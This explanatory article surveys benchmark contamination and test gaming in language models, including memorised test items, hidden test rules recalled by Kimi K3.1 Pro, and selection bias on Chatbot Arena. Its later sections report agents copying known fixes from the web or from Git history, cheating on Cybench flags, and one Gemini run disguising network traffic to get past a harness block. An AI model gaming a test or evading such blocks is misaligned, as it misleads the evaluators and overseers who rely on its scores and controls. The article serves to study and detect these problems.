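Under the strict rule, ERNIE loses 16.6 points and falls from first place to last, and the looser rules give the same ranking. Baidu compared ERNIE with the same three rivals when it released the model on 5 November 2026, so the result bears directly on its launch claims. The result may also affect later products, because Baidu has since released a post-trained model built on this base, according to IT之家's *百度文心 5.5 Flash Preview 正式开源*. The scores in that report are for different benchmarks, such as Terminal-Bench, so the recited items don't directly discredit them.

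### How much the recited items were worth

Marking a recited item wrong assumes that the model could not have solved it without having seen it. For many items this is clearly too harsh. Most of the 20 benchmarks are old and fairly easy, and DeepSeek's model scored 95.8% on OpenBookQA without reciting a single item. The Anti-Hack score is therefore a floor, as far as the recited items are concerned. If none of the other items leaked, then

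**Anti-Hack score ≤ score without leakage ≤ Anti-Hack score + share of items recited**

For ERNIE on GPQA, this gives a range of 33% to 67%. On GSM8K, the range is 17% to 97%, which is too wide to be useful.

Another estimate, following Singh and colleagues, is the model's score on the items it did not recite. Qin and colleagues don't report this score, but it can be calculated from their results. ERNIE recited 155 of the 448 GPQA questions and answered 147 of the other 293 correctly, which is 50%. The next table gives the same calculation for four benchmarks, with the reported scores of DeepSeek and Hy3 for comparison.

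| Benchmark | ERNIE, reported | ERNIE, Anti-Hack | ERNIE, unrecited items only | DeepSeek and Hy3, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% (6 items) | 76% and 89% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97% | 96% and 95% |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% | 84% and 85% |
| GPQA | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50% | 51% and 48% |

GPQA is the clearest case of a leak raising a score. ERNIE got 76% of the recited questions right and 50% of the rest, and the lower figure puts it level with its rivals. On OpenBookQA, the leak seems to have made little difference, because the score had almost no room to rise. HumanEval has only six unrecited problems, which is too few to draw a conclusion from.

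If all 20 scores are replaced in this way, ERNIE's average falls only from 85.2 to about 84, and it stays in first place. Its fall to last place therefore depends on giving no credit for recited items. But 84 is probably too high. A model that recites 427 of the 500 OpenBookQA questions has very likely seen the other 73, and may answer them from memory even though it didn't recite them. The results are consistent with a wide range of true averages.

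A model's failure to recite a benchmark is weak evidence that it did not train on it. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with more thorough tests, and its reference solutions can differ from the originals. ERNIE recited the question text of 98.8% of the HumanEval+ problems, but only 6.1% count as leaked under the strict rule, because the solution it wrote was usually not the one in the HumanEval+ file. Length limits can also hide leaks, since for some benchmarks the models could write only 256 tokens, which leaves little room for long items. Qin and colleagues warn that finding no matches does not establish that the training data was clean.

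Some matches are also false alarms. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word and have opposite answers, so a model that sees one sentence can easily write the other. All four models "recited" between 12.6% and 14.4% of it. Qin and colleagues say that these matches are not evidence of a leak, but still deduct them from the averages. This lowers each model's average by about half a point, which is more than a third of the total loss for DeepSeek and Hy3, so the two cleanest models are even cleaner than the averages suggest.

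### Hidden rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hidden requirements in agent benchmarks can provide another kind of evidence. In Terminal-Bench, an agent works at a command line and hidden tests check the result. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes between hiding test cases, which is legitimate, and hiding requirements, which is not. The scikit-learn task that demanded the exact wording of an unseen warning had a hidden requirement. This is a fault in the task, but it can help detect contamination, because a model that states the requirement must have guessed it or learned it elsewhere.

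Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research looked for memorisation in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2026. Their technical report of 3 November, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, has not been peer reviewed. According to Qin and colleagues, the model stated rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests as if they were in its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, K3.1 Pro kept following the old rule.

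Qin and colleagues repeated the test on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in two ways. In one, K3.1 Pro and K3 each worked on 63 tasks as usual, once per task, and another model checked their reasoning for rules that appeared neither in the instructions nor in the tool outputs. It found such rules in nine tasks for K3.1 Pro (14.3%) and one for K3 (1.6%). The 95% Wilson interval for K3.1 Pro is 8% to 25%, so its result is compatible with the original 23.3%.

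In the other version, the testers wrote the opening of the model's private reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed hidden rules in 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so in six. This method encourages the model to make things up, so the difference between the two models is more informative than either number alone.

Guesswork could explain some of these cases. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allow for each voice, although the instructions give none. But harmony textbooks give conventional vocal ranges, so a model could supply them from general knowledge. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* adds some support for this explanation. In 2,544 transcripts from biology tasks, Kimi K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even where there was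 none, and spent much of its effort working out what the test's author wanted. A model with this habit might well invent plausible rules and treat them as instructions.

A second example is harder to explain as a guess. In a task about radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered applying an extra correction to its result and had a physical reason to do so. It left the correction out because, it wrote, its instructions forbade it. The instructions did not forbid it, and the model's answer was within the range that the hidden test accepts. The habit that LatchBio found also can't explain the difference between the two models, because K3 had the habit but rarely stated hidden rules. And a model that was only guessing should have dropped its guess when the edited task told it to do something else. It seems likely that K3.1 Pro was trained on at least some of the tests, or close copies of them.

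If so, it probably happened in post-training. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Reinforcement learning can teach a hidden rule even if the model never reads the test, because it rewards only attempts that happen to follow the rule.

K3.1 Pro stated a hidden rule in nine of those 63 tasks, but Qin and colleagues don't say how many of the nine it passed, so the effect on its score is unknown. If it passed all nine and would otherwise have failed them all, its score on the 63 tasks would be 14 points too high. Its reported result on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and 7.5 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. An effect of 7 points, half that maximum, would account for almost all of its lead over Astra.

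Neither Moonshot nor Baidu appears to have replied publicly to these findings. Either company could settle much of the matter by searching its training data for the test items and publishing the result.

### What a user can test through an API

Most users reach a commercial model through an API, a connection that lets their software send text to the model and receive text back. They can't search the training data, and often can't see token probabilities or stop the model from ending its answer. They can still run a simple recitation test:

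1. Turn off web search and other tools, so that the model has only its memory to draw on.
2. Draw about 100 items at random from the benchmark. Write or find 100 control items in the same format that the model can't have seen.
3. Give the model as little as possible, such as an item's ID or its first few words, and ask for the exact text and the reference answer. Repeat each request a few times.
4. Count only matches on details that nobody could guess, such as unusual numbers, long passages or spelling mistakes.
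5. If the benchmark has a canary string, give the model the first half and ask for the rest.

If the model reproduces 12 of the 100 benchmark items and none of the controls, it has almost certainly seen the benchmark. The user can then compare its accuracy on the recited items with its accuracy on the others, as with GPQA above. Twelve items are too few to measure that difference well, so the user would need a larger sample.

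A result of zero out of 100 is much less informative. The Wilson interval then runs up to 3.7%, but this limits only how much of the benchmark the model will recite in response to that particular request, not how much it has seen. Post-training teaches models to stop when they have answered, and often to refuse to copy out long texts, so a chat model may recite far less than its base model.

If an agent benchmark's test files are public and the API shows the model's reasoning, a user can also check that reasoning for rules that appear in the tests but not in the instructions. This takes little extra work because it uses transcripts from an ordinary run.

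Open weights, which anyone can download, allow the stronger tests that Qin and colleagues used, but the hardware can be a serious obstacle. K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when heavily compressed, far more than a desktop computer can run. Most users will find it more practical to give the model new or altered questions and check whether its score drops, since this works even if the model never recites anything.

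## Testing whether the model was tuned to the benchmark

Even if a model hasn't memorized a benchmark's answers, it can score higher than its ability warrants because its developer tuned it to the test. Keeping the test private would prevent much of this, but most benchmarks are public. Outsiders therefore compare the model's benchmark score with its score on new questions of the same kind and difficulty. The two scores should be about the same if the benchmark result comes from general ability.

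### How developers tune a model to a test

The most direct way to tune a model to a benchmark is to train it on similar tasks. A developer can show a strong model a few benchmark questions and have it write thousands more in the same style. Training on these questions may teach the developer's model something useful, but it will probably help most on that benchmark.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured how much such data can improve a model's results. (They are a different team from the Singh and colleagues who developed ConTAM.) They studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The team trained several versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from Arena conversations. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard,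 a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena data brought only limited benefits on other tasks.

Developers can also train a model to give answers in the form a benchmark rewards. A program that grades arithmetic questions may look for a number after a particular marker, so a model that always writes the marker won't lose points for putting correct answers in the wrong place. When the grader is a person or another model, the developer can train for the kind of answer that grader tends to rate highly. In 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, who described the entered version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer.

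Tuning can also happen without any special training. Developers run benchmarks throughout development and use the scores to choose training data, settings and the version to release. Each choice may be sensible, but after many of them the model is partly fitted to the peculiarities of those benchmarks. If the developer publishes only the best result, the score is also partly due to luck.

### How much luck the best version has

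Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model. Each measured score differs from the true score by an independent, normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. (Identical runs of DeepSWE-preview on SWE-bench Verified varied by about that much.) The chance that a given version scores at least 2.25 points (1.5 standard deviations) too high is 6.7%. The chance that none of the ten does is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 50%. So half the time, the highest of the ten scores is at least 2.25 points too high.

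The average is slightly higher. For N versions, the expected excess is σ × m(N), where

**m(N) = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx**

Here φ(x) is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The formula averages over every possible value x of the highest error: any of the N versions may have that error, and the other N − 1 must have errors below it. For ten versions, m is 1.54, so the best score is expected to be 1.54 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3 points too high.

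The excess is smaller if the versions' errors are correlated. All the versions usually attempt the same tasks, and if those tasks happen to suit this family of models, every version scores too high together. An error that all versions share can't help one of them win. If ρ is the correlation between two versions' errors, the expected excess from selection is

**σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)**

| Versions tested | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
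|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |

Versions that differ only in a late training setting probably have highly correlated errors, apart from the variation between runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, testing 50 versions instead of ten raises the expected excess by only about one point, even when the errors are independent.

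The versions may also differ in real ability, in which case choosing the highest scorer does tend to find a better model. If the ten versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as their independent errors, the winner will score about 3.3 points above the average version's true score, and on average half of that lead will come from real ability and half from luck.

Running the chosen version again and publishing only the second result removes the luck of a good run, but a version that happens to fit these particular tasks will benefit from that fit again. Only new tasks can show how much of the score depends on it.

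### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes against the lower-ranked model. Different users test each version of a model with different prompts, so the errors in the versions' scores are more nearly independent than on a fixed set of tasks. Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions therefore raises the reported score more.

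From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected random battles from the Arena site and counted the anonymous models that belonged to each developer. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4, Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The site let developers test models privately and did not require them to publish the results. Singh and colleagues did not have the private models' scores, so they could not tell from the count whether Meta chose its public model by its Arena score, or how much it gained if it did.

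To estimate the possible gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, on the leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with margins of error of about 21 points each, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Several of them worked at Cohere, which develops the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

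Arena, as the site is now called, correctly replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected statistical noise. But choosing the highest score turns that noise into an inflated result. With these margins, the higher of two equally good copies' scores will be about six points too high on average, and the highest of 27 would be about 22 points too high.

Arena's first, shorter response was that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was disappointed because this did not address the paper's main point. If a developer tests 27 versions and releases the one with the highest score, the published score is that model's own, but it is still likely to be too high.

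The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The result depends heavily on that spread. If errors are independent, a gain of 100 points from ten versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among their scores, compared with about 27 for the 50-point gain and about five for Arena's estimate. The margins for the identical copies imply a standard deviation of about 11, so the 100-point figure looks far too high for luck alone. Real differences between versions could produce a larger gain, but, as Arena says, helping developers find their best model is a legitimate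 use of the site.

Arena's strongest argument is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release. These new votes didn't affect the developer's choice, so adding them reduces the bias. If a score is 22 points too high after 2,000 votes, adding 2,000 new ones reduces the expected excess to about 11. Counting only the new votes would remove it. But the early score can still mislead people, because a launch gets most of its attention in the first few days.

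The operators have since changed some of the rules. Under its September policy (LMArena, 2025), the site marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. The site also commits to keeping a public list of retired models. Arena (2026) requires developers to confirm in writing that the model they tested is identical to the one they will release, and the site removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. This rule would have applied to the customised Llama 4 model.

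The 2025 policy did not adopt the paper's main recommendations, which were to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, with a suggested limit of three. It explicitly lets every developer test multiple versions, if there is capacity, and receive the results privately. Developers also receive conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues found that entering three versions instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9% to 19.4%. Private testing can therefore help a developer train its model for the site's users, as well as pick a version that scored well by luck.

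### New questions and reference models

A newly written replica of a benchmark can reveal tuning that a developer has not disclosed. A well-known early example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. They wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match the school arithmetic in GSM8K, and checked that people found the two sets about equally hard. Some models scored up to about eight percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

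A lower score on a replica is evidence of tuning or memorisation only if the replica is no harder than the original. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) suggests that slight differences between GSM8K and its replica GSM1k may explain part of the gap in scores. Its method corrects for differences in difficulty by giving both tests to a group of reference models.

Suppose five reference models score 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% on the new questions, and 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% on the original benchmark. The new questions are clearly harder. A sixth model scores 50% on the new questions and 72% on the original. A score of 50% on the new questions corresponds to 60% on the original, so 10 points of the 22-point drop come from difficulty. The other 12 are unexplained. In general,

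**unexplained excess = original score − original score predicted from the new questions**

To make the prediction, ConStat ranks the reference models' scores on each test, pairs the scores with the same rank and fits a smooth curve through the pairs. It then repeats the calculation with random resamples of the questions and reference models to get a margin of error for the excess.

ConStat can compare a model's benchmark score with its results on rephrased questions, new questions in the same style or a different benchmark of the same skill. If the score is higher than all three results predict, the model may have learned little beyond the original wording. If the score is too high only relative to the different benchmark, the explanation may be harmless. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 59% on GSM8K, 36 points more than its result on another mathematics benchmark predicted. Dekoninck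 and colleagues suspect the answer format was the reason, since GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning and the other benchmark requires an immediate choice.

The ConStat paper tested its detection method on 70 copies of two small models, trained on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them, and discarded nine whose training had gone wrong. Only half of each benchmark was used for training, so scores on the other half showed how much the training had inflated the results. Using new questions for comparison, ConStat detected 98% of the remaining models, while the best competing method detected 71%. Its estimates of the inflation were also close to the true values. Rephrased questions worked less well, because models trained on paraphrases could handle other paraphrases too. The experiment tested only for exposure to the questions, so the 98% may not apply to subtler forms of tuning.

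The method uses only scores, so it should also detect the effects of training on look-alike data or of selection, but it can't tell them apart from memorisation. Dekoninck and colleagues call all of these "contamination". They examined three models at the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with thousands of entries. On GSM8K, all three scored about nine points higher than expected from their results on new questions. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest selection as a possible cause, since people often made such models by merging existing ones and chose the settings by benchmark score.

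An outsider can make a rough version of this comparison from published scores alone, provided the same tester ran all the models under the same conditions. The result is still relative, so if the developers of the reference models also tuned them to the benchmark, the inflation all the models share will not show up.

### Altered coding tasks

New coding tasks take a lot of work to write, so some testers alter existing ones. Gavin and Justin Lo published MaxxBench in October 2026. They started from 89 tasks in the coding benchmark DeepSWE (not the model DeepSWE-preview) and changed the requirements or the starting code, for example by requiring lowercase filenames. They updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

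According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmark results, DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, and the solutions were not submitted to the public projects involved. A model is therefore less likely to have seen DeepSWE's solutions in ordinary training data than SWE-bench's, although someone could still have trained it on DeepSWE itself.

Qin and colleagues replicated the comparison for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* with two models in one harness. They made four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one. The unequal numbers of attempts affect the precision of the averages but shouldn't favour either set of tasks.

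| | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Altered tasks | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Drop (points) | 15.8 | 13.3 |

If each average came from one attempt at each of 89 unrelated tasks, the margin of error on the drop would be about 13 points for DeepSeek and 12 for Kimi. The real margins are probably narrower because the testers repeated each task and the two sets contain matching tasks. Both drops are therefore probably real. The 2.5-point difference between them is too small to show that one model was tuned more heavily than the other.

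Qin and colleagues think the results suggest that leading models may overfit to particular benchmarks. But the altered tasks may also be harder, because a new requirement gives an agent another way to fail, even if it has never seen the original task. Both models kept slightly more than 80% of their original pass rate. If about 18% of otherwise good patches failed the new requirement, that alone would account for both drops. We would expect similar losses if the tasks were harder, but also if the two models had been tuned to a similar degree.

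The replication covers only two recent models, so it lacks a control group that nobody could have tuned to DeepSWE, such as models released before the benchmark. If such models lost 10 points on the same pairs of tasks, tuning or memorisation could explain only about three points of DeepSeek's drop and six of Kimi's. Older models usually start from lower scores, so it would be safer to use several of them and fit a curve, as ConStat does. Experienced programmers could also attempt both sets, although 178 long coding tasks would take a lot of time.

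Benchmark authors could get a clearer answer by writing two versions of every task before publication and tossing a coin for each task to decide which version to publish. The published and unpublished sets would then be equally difficult on average. If a model later did better on the published versions, the cause would be their publication, through either tuning or memorisation. By the cautious formula for two separate scores, distinguishing a five-point advantage from chance near an 80% pass rate would take about 500 pairs.

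Failed attempts at a modified benchmark task may help show whether the model was tuned to the original. If an agent reads a new instruction to use lowercase filenames and still writes the original names, it is probably following a habit from the original task. If it uses the right names but breaks another part of the program, it may just have found the task difficult. The share of failures that meet the old requirement and violate the new one would therefore be more informative than the overall drop in score.

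### Whether rankings survive heavy reuse

Research on older kinds of machine learning suggests that reusing a test often does less damage than one might expect. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, a drop about as large as those on MaxxBench. Recht and colleagues attributed it mainly to slightly harder images. But the models' order stayed largely the same, and those that had improved most on the old test also improved on the new one.

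Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, provides a second check. Competitors can submit entries repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data, while their scores on a hidden part decide the final result. Roelofs and colleagues compared the two scores across more than 100 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

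The selection formula helps explain this. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is only 0.2 points. Choosing the best of ten equally accurate models would add about 0.3 points to the reported score, even if their errors were independent. On a coding benchmark with 500 tasks and an 80% pass rate, the standard error is 1.8 points, and the same choice could add up to 2.8 points. Similar models tend to fail on the same items, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller in both cases.

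For language models, then, selection alone probably won't overturn a large lead. Some other evidence is also reassuring. The leading models did well on GSM1k, and none of Dekoninck and colleagues' 20 reference models, all from established developers, did significantly worse than expected on rephrased questions. Tests with new questions found four significant cases, with estimated effects of three to eight points. On MaxxBench, Kimi stayed ahead of DeepSeek after both models' scores fell.

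However, the older studies mostly concern people who had fixed training data and used the test to choose between models. Language model developers also choose the training data, and can produce as many tasks resembling the benchmark's as they want. The ArenaHard experiment shows that this can double a score with little benefit elsewhere. Some models have also memorised test items, which was much less of a concern in a study of repeated test use in image recognition. And models close in rank can swap places even when the overall ranking stays largely the same. The ImageNet result is a good reason to believe a 20-point lead, but it is little help in judging a two-point lead on a benchmark with a few hundred tasks.

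## Checking whether an agent looked up the answers

An agent that looks up an answer during the test is easier to catch than a model that has memorised it. A tester can block the agent's access to places where the answer might be, run the same tasks again and see how far the score falls. The tester can also read the transcripts, which show the agent's commands and searches.

### Where agents find existing solutions

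In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the nearest copy of the original fix is often in the agent's project folder. Programmers usually keep code in Git, which stores a snapshot of the project, called a commit, each time someone records a change. To build a task, benchmark authors often copy the whole project and reset it to the commit before the fix. This changes the files in the folder but leaves the later commits in storage. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that even deleting the labels that point to those commits does not remove the commits until Git runs a separate clean-up. An agent that searches the full history may therefore find the fix, along with a message describing the bug. The remedy is to delete the history before the agent starts, leaving a project with a single commit.

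The fix may also be on the project's GitHub page, in a web archive or in another release of the same software. Access to other releases is hard to block because agents often need to install packages. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes this problem at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. One agent tried to download an older release of Astropy, an astronomy library, to read an earlier version of the function it had to repair.

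The strictest remedy is to block all of the agent's network access except to the server that runs the model, as Dan and colleagues do for SWE-Bench Pro V2. They also turn off web tools that the scaffold runs outside the agent's isolated environment, because a network block on that environment would not stop those tools. In one run, Gemini disguised a request to a package server as traffic to the model's server, but the harness blocked it.

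Copies of the benchmark are a third source of answers, for question-and-answer tests as well as coding tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent that searches the web over many steps, on six medical benchmarks and checked whether any page it visited contained both the question and its answer. The agent found such a page for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) from MedMCQA, an older collection of exam questions, but for only 23 of 2,450 from the newer MedXpertQA. Exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy the older questions.

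When the agent found the answer, its accuracy was usually above 95%. Still, Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised scores by 4% at most, much less than the share of MedMCQA questions with leaked answers. The agent could probably have answered most of those questions anyway, since it got 72% of MedMCQA right with web search turned off. Blocking known copies of a benchmark helps, but nobody can list every forum that discusses an exam question, so new or private questions are safer.

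Finally, the scaffold may give an agent the answer, because it supplies part of the prompt. The scaffold's developer can include worked solutions to the test tasks or notes from earlier attempts at them. This could happen by accident if the developer collects tips while practising on the benchmark. Blocking network access doesn't prevent this, but a tester can run the model in a standard scaffold, or search the full prompt and every file the scaffold adds for pieces of the reference solutions.

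### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published an audit of how often agents retrieve known fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the company had an AI agent read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8, at its "max" effort setting, on SWE-Bench Pro. The auditing agent saw each task and transcript but not whether the attempt had passed. It concluded that Opus had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

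In 57% of all transcripts, including failed attempts, Opus found the fix online and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. Sometimes the test environment revealed that a fix existed. In a task from the related benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing program, using the copy installed on the test machine. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

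Cursor then repeated the test in a stricter harness that deleted the project history before each attempt, restored it only for grading, and blocked all network access except to a list of package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

Cursor also ran SWE-bench Multilingual in both harnesses, and the results show how retrieval can affect a comparison between models.

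| System | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 is almost three points ahead of Opus 4.6 in the standard harness but more than four points behind in the strict one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from 14.8 points to 6.0 in the strict harness, so about 60% of the apparent improvement depended on open access.

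The small drop for Opus 4.6 is also a useful control. A strict harness can lower scores for reasons unrelated to cheating, for example by stopping an agent from reading documentation. If that had happened often, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than a fraction of a point. This suggests that the restrictions did not make many tasks impossible, though they could still have affected newer models more, since those may make more use of online documentation.

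Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a model that competes with the others in the table, and Jain's article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. But Jain also reports that Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop of any model in the SWE-Bench Pro comparison.

The figures also depend on Cursor's set-up. Some of its copies of SWE-bench tasks were made before a fix that removed later commits from the history, so a tester with newer copies would probably see agents retrieve fewer answers that way. Jain reports that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

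### How much of the score depended on retrieval

Subtracting every retrieved pass from the score would underestimate what Opus can do without retrieval. Assuming the 731 transcripts come from the run that scored 87.1%, the retrieved passes accounted for 0.63 × 87.1, or about 55 points, and subtracting them would leave 32%. But Opus lost only 14 points when Cursor closed the routes, so it must have been able to pass most of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

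To estimate the share, let p be the pass rate with open access, r the share of passes that the agent retrieved, and s the share of those that it would have passed anyway. If closing the routes affects only the retrieved passes, then

**drop in score = p × r × (1 − s)**

For Opus 4.8, 14.1 = 87.1 × 0.63 × (1 − s), so s is about 0.74. Roughly three quarters of the retrieved passes still passed without retrieval. The share of retrieved passes is not enough to correct a score, because if s is unknown, the score without retrieval could be anywhere from 32% to 87%.

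An agent may look up a fix it could have written, since copying takes less work. A pass in the strict harness also doesn't prove that the agent worked out the fix itself, because the model may have memorised it, and Cursor still allowed access to package registries, which can hold later versions of the code. The 73.0% may therefore still be too high as a measure of problem-solving.

Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, found similar results. Dan and colleagues report that an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks (68%). Losing the other 114 passes lowers its score on the 731-task benchmark by 15.6 percentage points, though some of those losses may be due to ordinary variation between runs.

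A paired comparison can allow for this, because chance also turns some failures into passes. SWE-Bench Pro Verified is a separate repair of the same benchmark, which blocks code-hosting sites and hides material from the tests. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking these leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while only 15 results changed in the other direction. If b tasks change from pass to fail, c change from fail to pass, and there are N tasks in all, the drop and its standard error are

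**drop = (b − c) / N**

**SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N**

If the model attempted all 731 tasks, the drop is 23.4 points, with a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses. There were 15 gains and 186 losses, which suggests that chance accounts for only a small part of the losses.

The size of the drop depends heavily on the model. When Dan and colleagues left the network open on SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 of those it downloaded the task's own project. Even if the download had turned all 25 from failures into passes, it would have raised the score by less than four points. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract 14 points from every SWE-Bench Pro score because Opus 4.8 lost 14.

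### Telling the agent not to look

Closing off the web takes some engineering, so testers may prefer to tell the agent not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested how well this works. They gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a collection of past hacking competition problems. In each task, the agent has to find a hidden string, called a flag, usually by exploiting a weakness in a program. The agents had web search, so they could look for the walkthroughs that competitors often publish after a competition.

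Every model attempted every task once under each of three prompts. One prompt had no rule about cheating. Another told the agent to solve the task legitimately, without searching for the flag or a solution and without reading the flag from the test system. The strictest prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

| Prompt | All passes | Passes without cheating | Passes with cheating | Tasks with any attempt to cheat |
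|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 210 | 132 | 78 (37.1%) | 33.0% |
| Rule | 204 | 174 | 30 (14.7%) | 18.6% |
| Rule and warning | 185 | 174 | 11 (5.9%) | 8.5% |

(The middle row covers 21 models, because Grok 4.20 stopped without attempting most of the tasks.)

The 37.1% figure needs some care because Kouremetis and colleagues counted a pass as cheating if the transcript contained a search for a walkthrough or an attempt to read the flag from the test system, whether or not this produced the answer. The prompt also had no rule, so an agent that used the search tool it had been given wasn't breaking any instruction. CAISI had found cheating in only about 0.3% of its Cybench records. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the difference partly to their broader definition and partly to the lack of a rule in their prompt.

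The number of passes without cheating rose from 132 to 174 when the prompt contained a rule against searching for solutions, which fits the pattern in Cursor's results. Many agents that had searched for a solution could solve the task when told not to search.

Simple corrections for cheating can be misleading, as Claude Opus 4.8's results show. With no rule against cheating, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks, but it cheated on 11 of those and tried to cheat on the four it failed. Counting the 11 cheated passes as failures gives it 8 out of 23, or 35%. Leaving out all 15 tasks on which it tried to cheat gives 8 out of 8, or 100%. When the prompt told it not to cheat, it solved 20 of the 23 tasks (87%) with no sign of cheating. Rerunning the tasks with that instruction is a better guide than either correction, although a single run is not exact. Under the strictest prompt, Opus 4.8 solved only 14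 tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs can differ by about four tasks by chance, so chance may explain much of that drop, or the warning may have discouraged some legitimate work.

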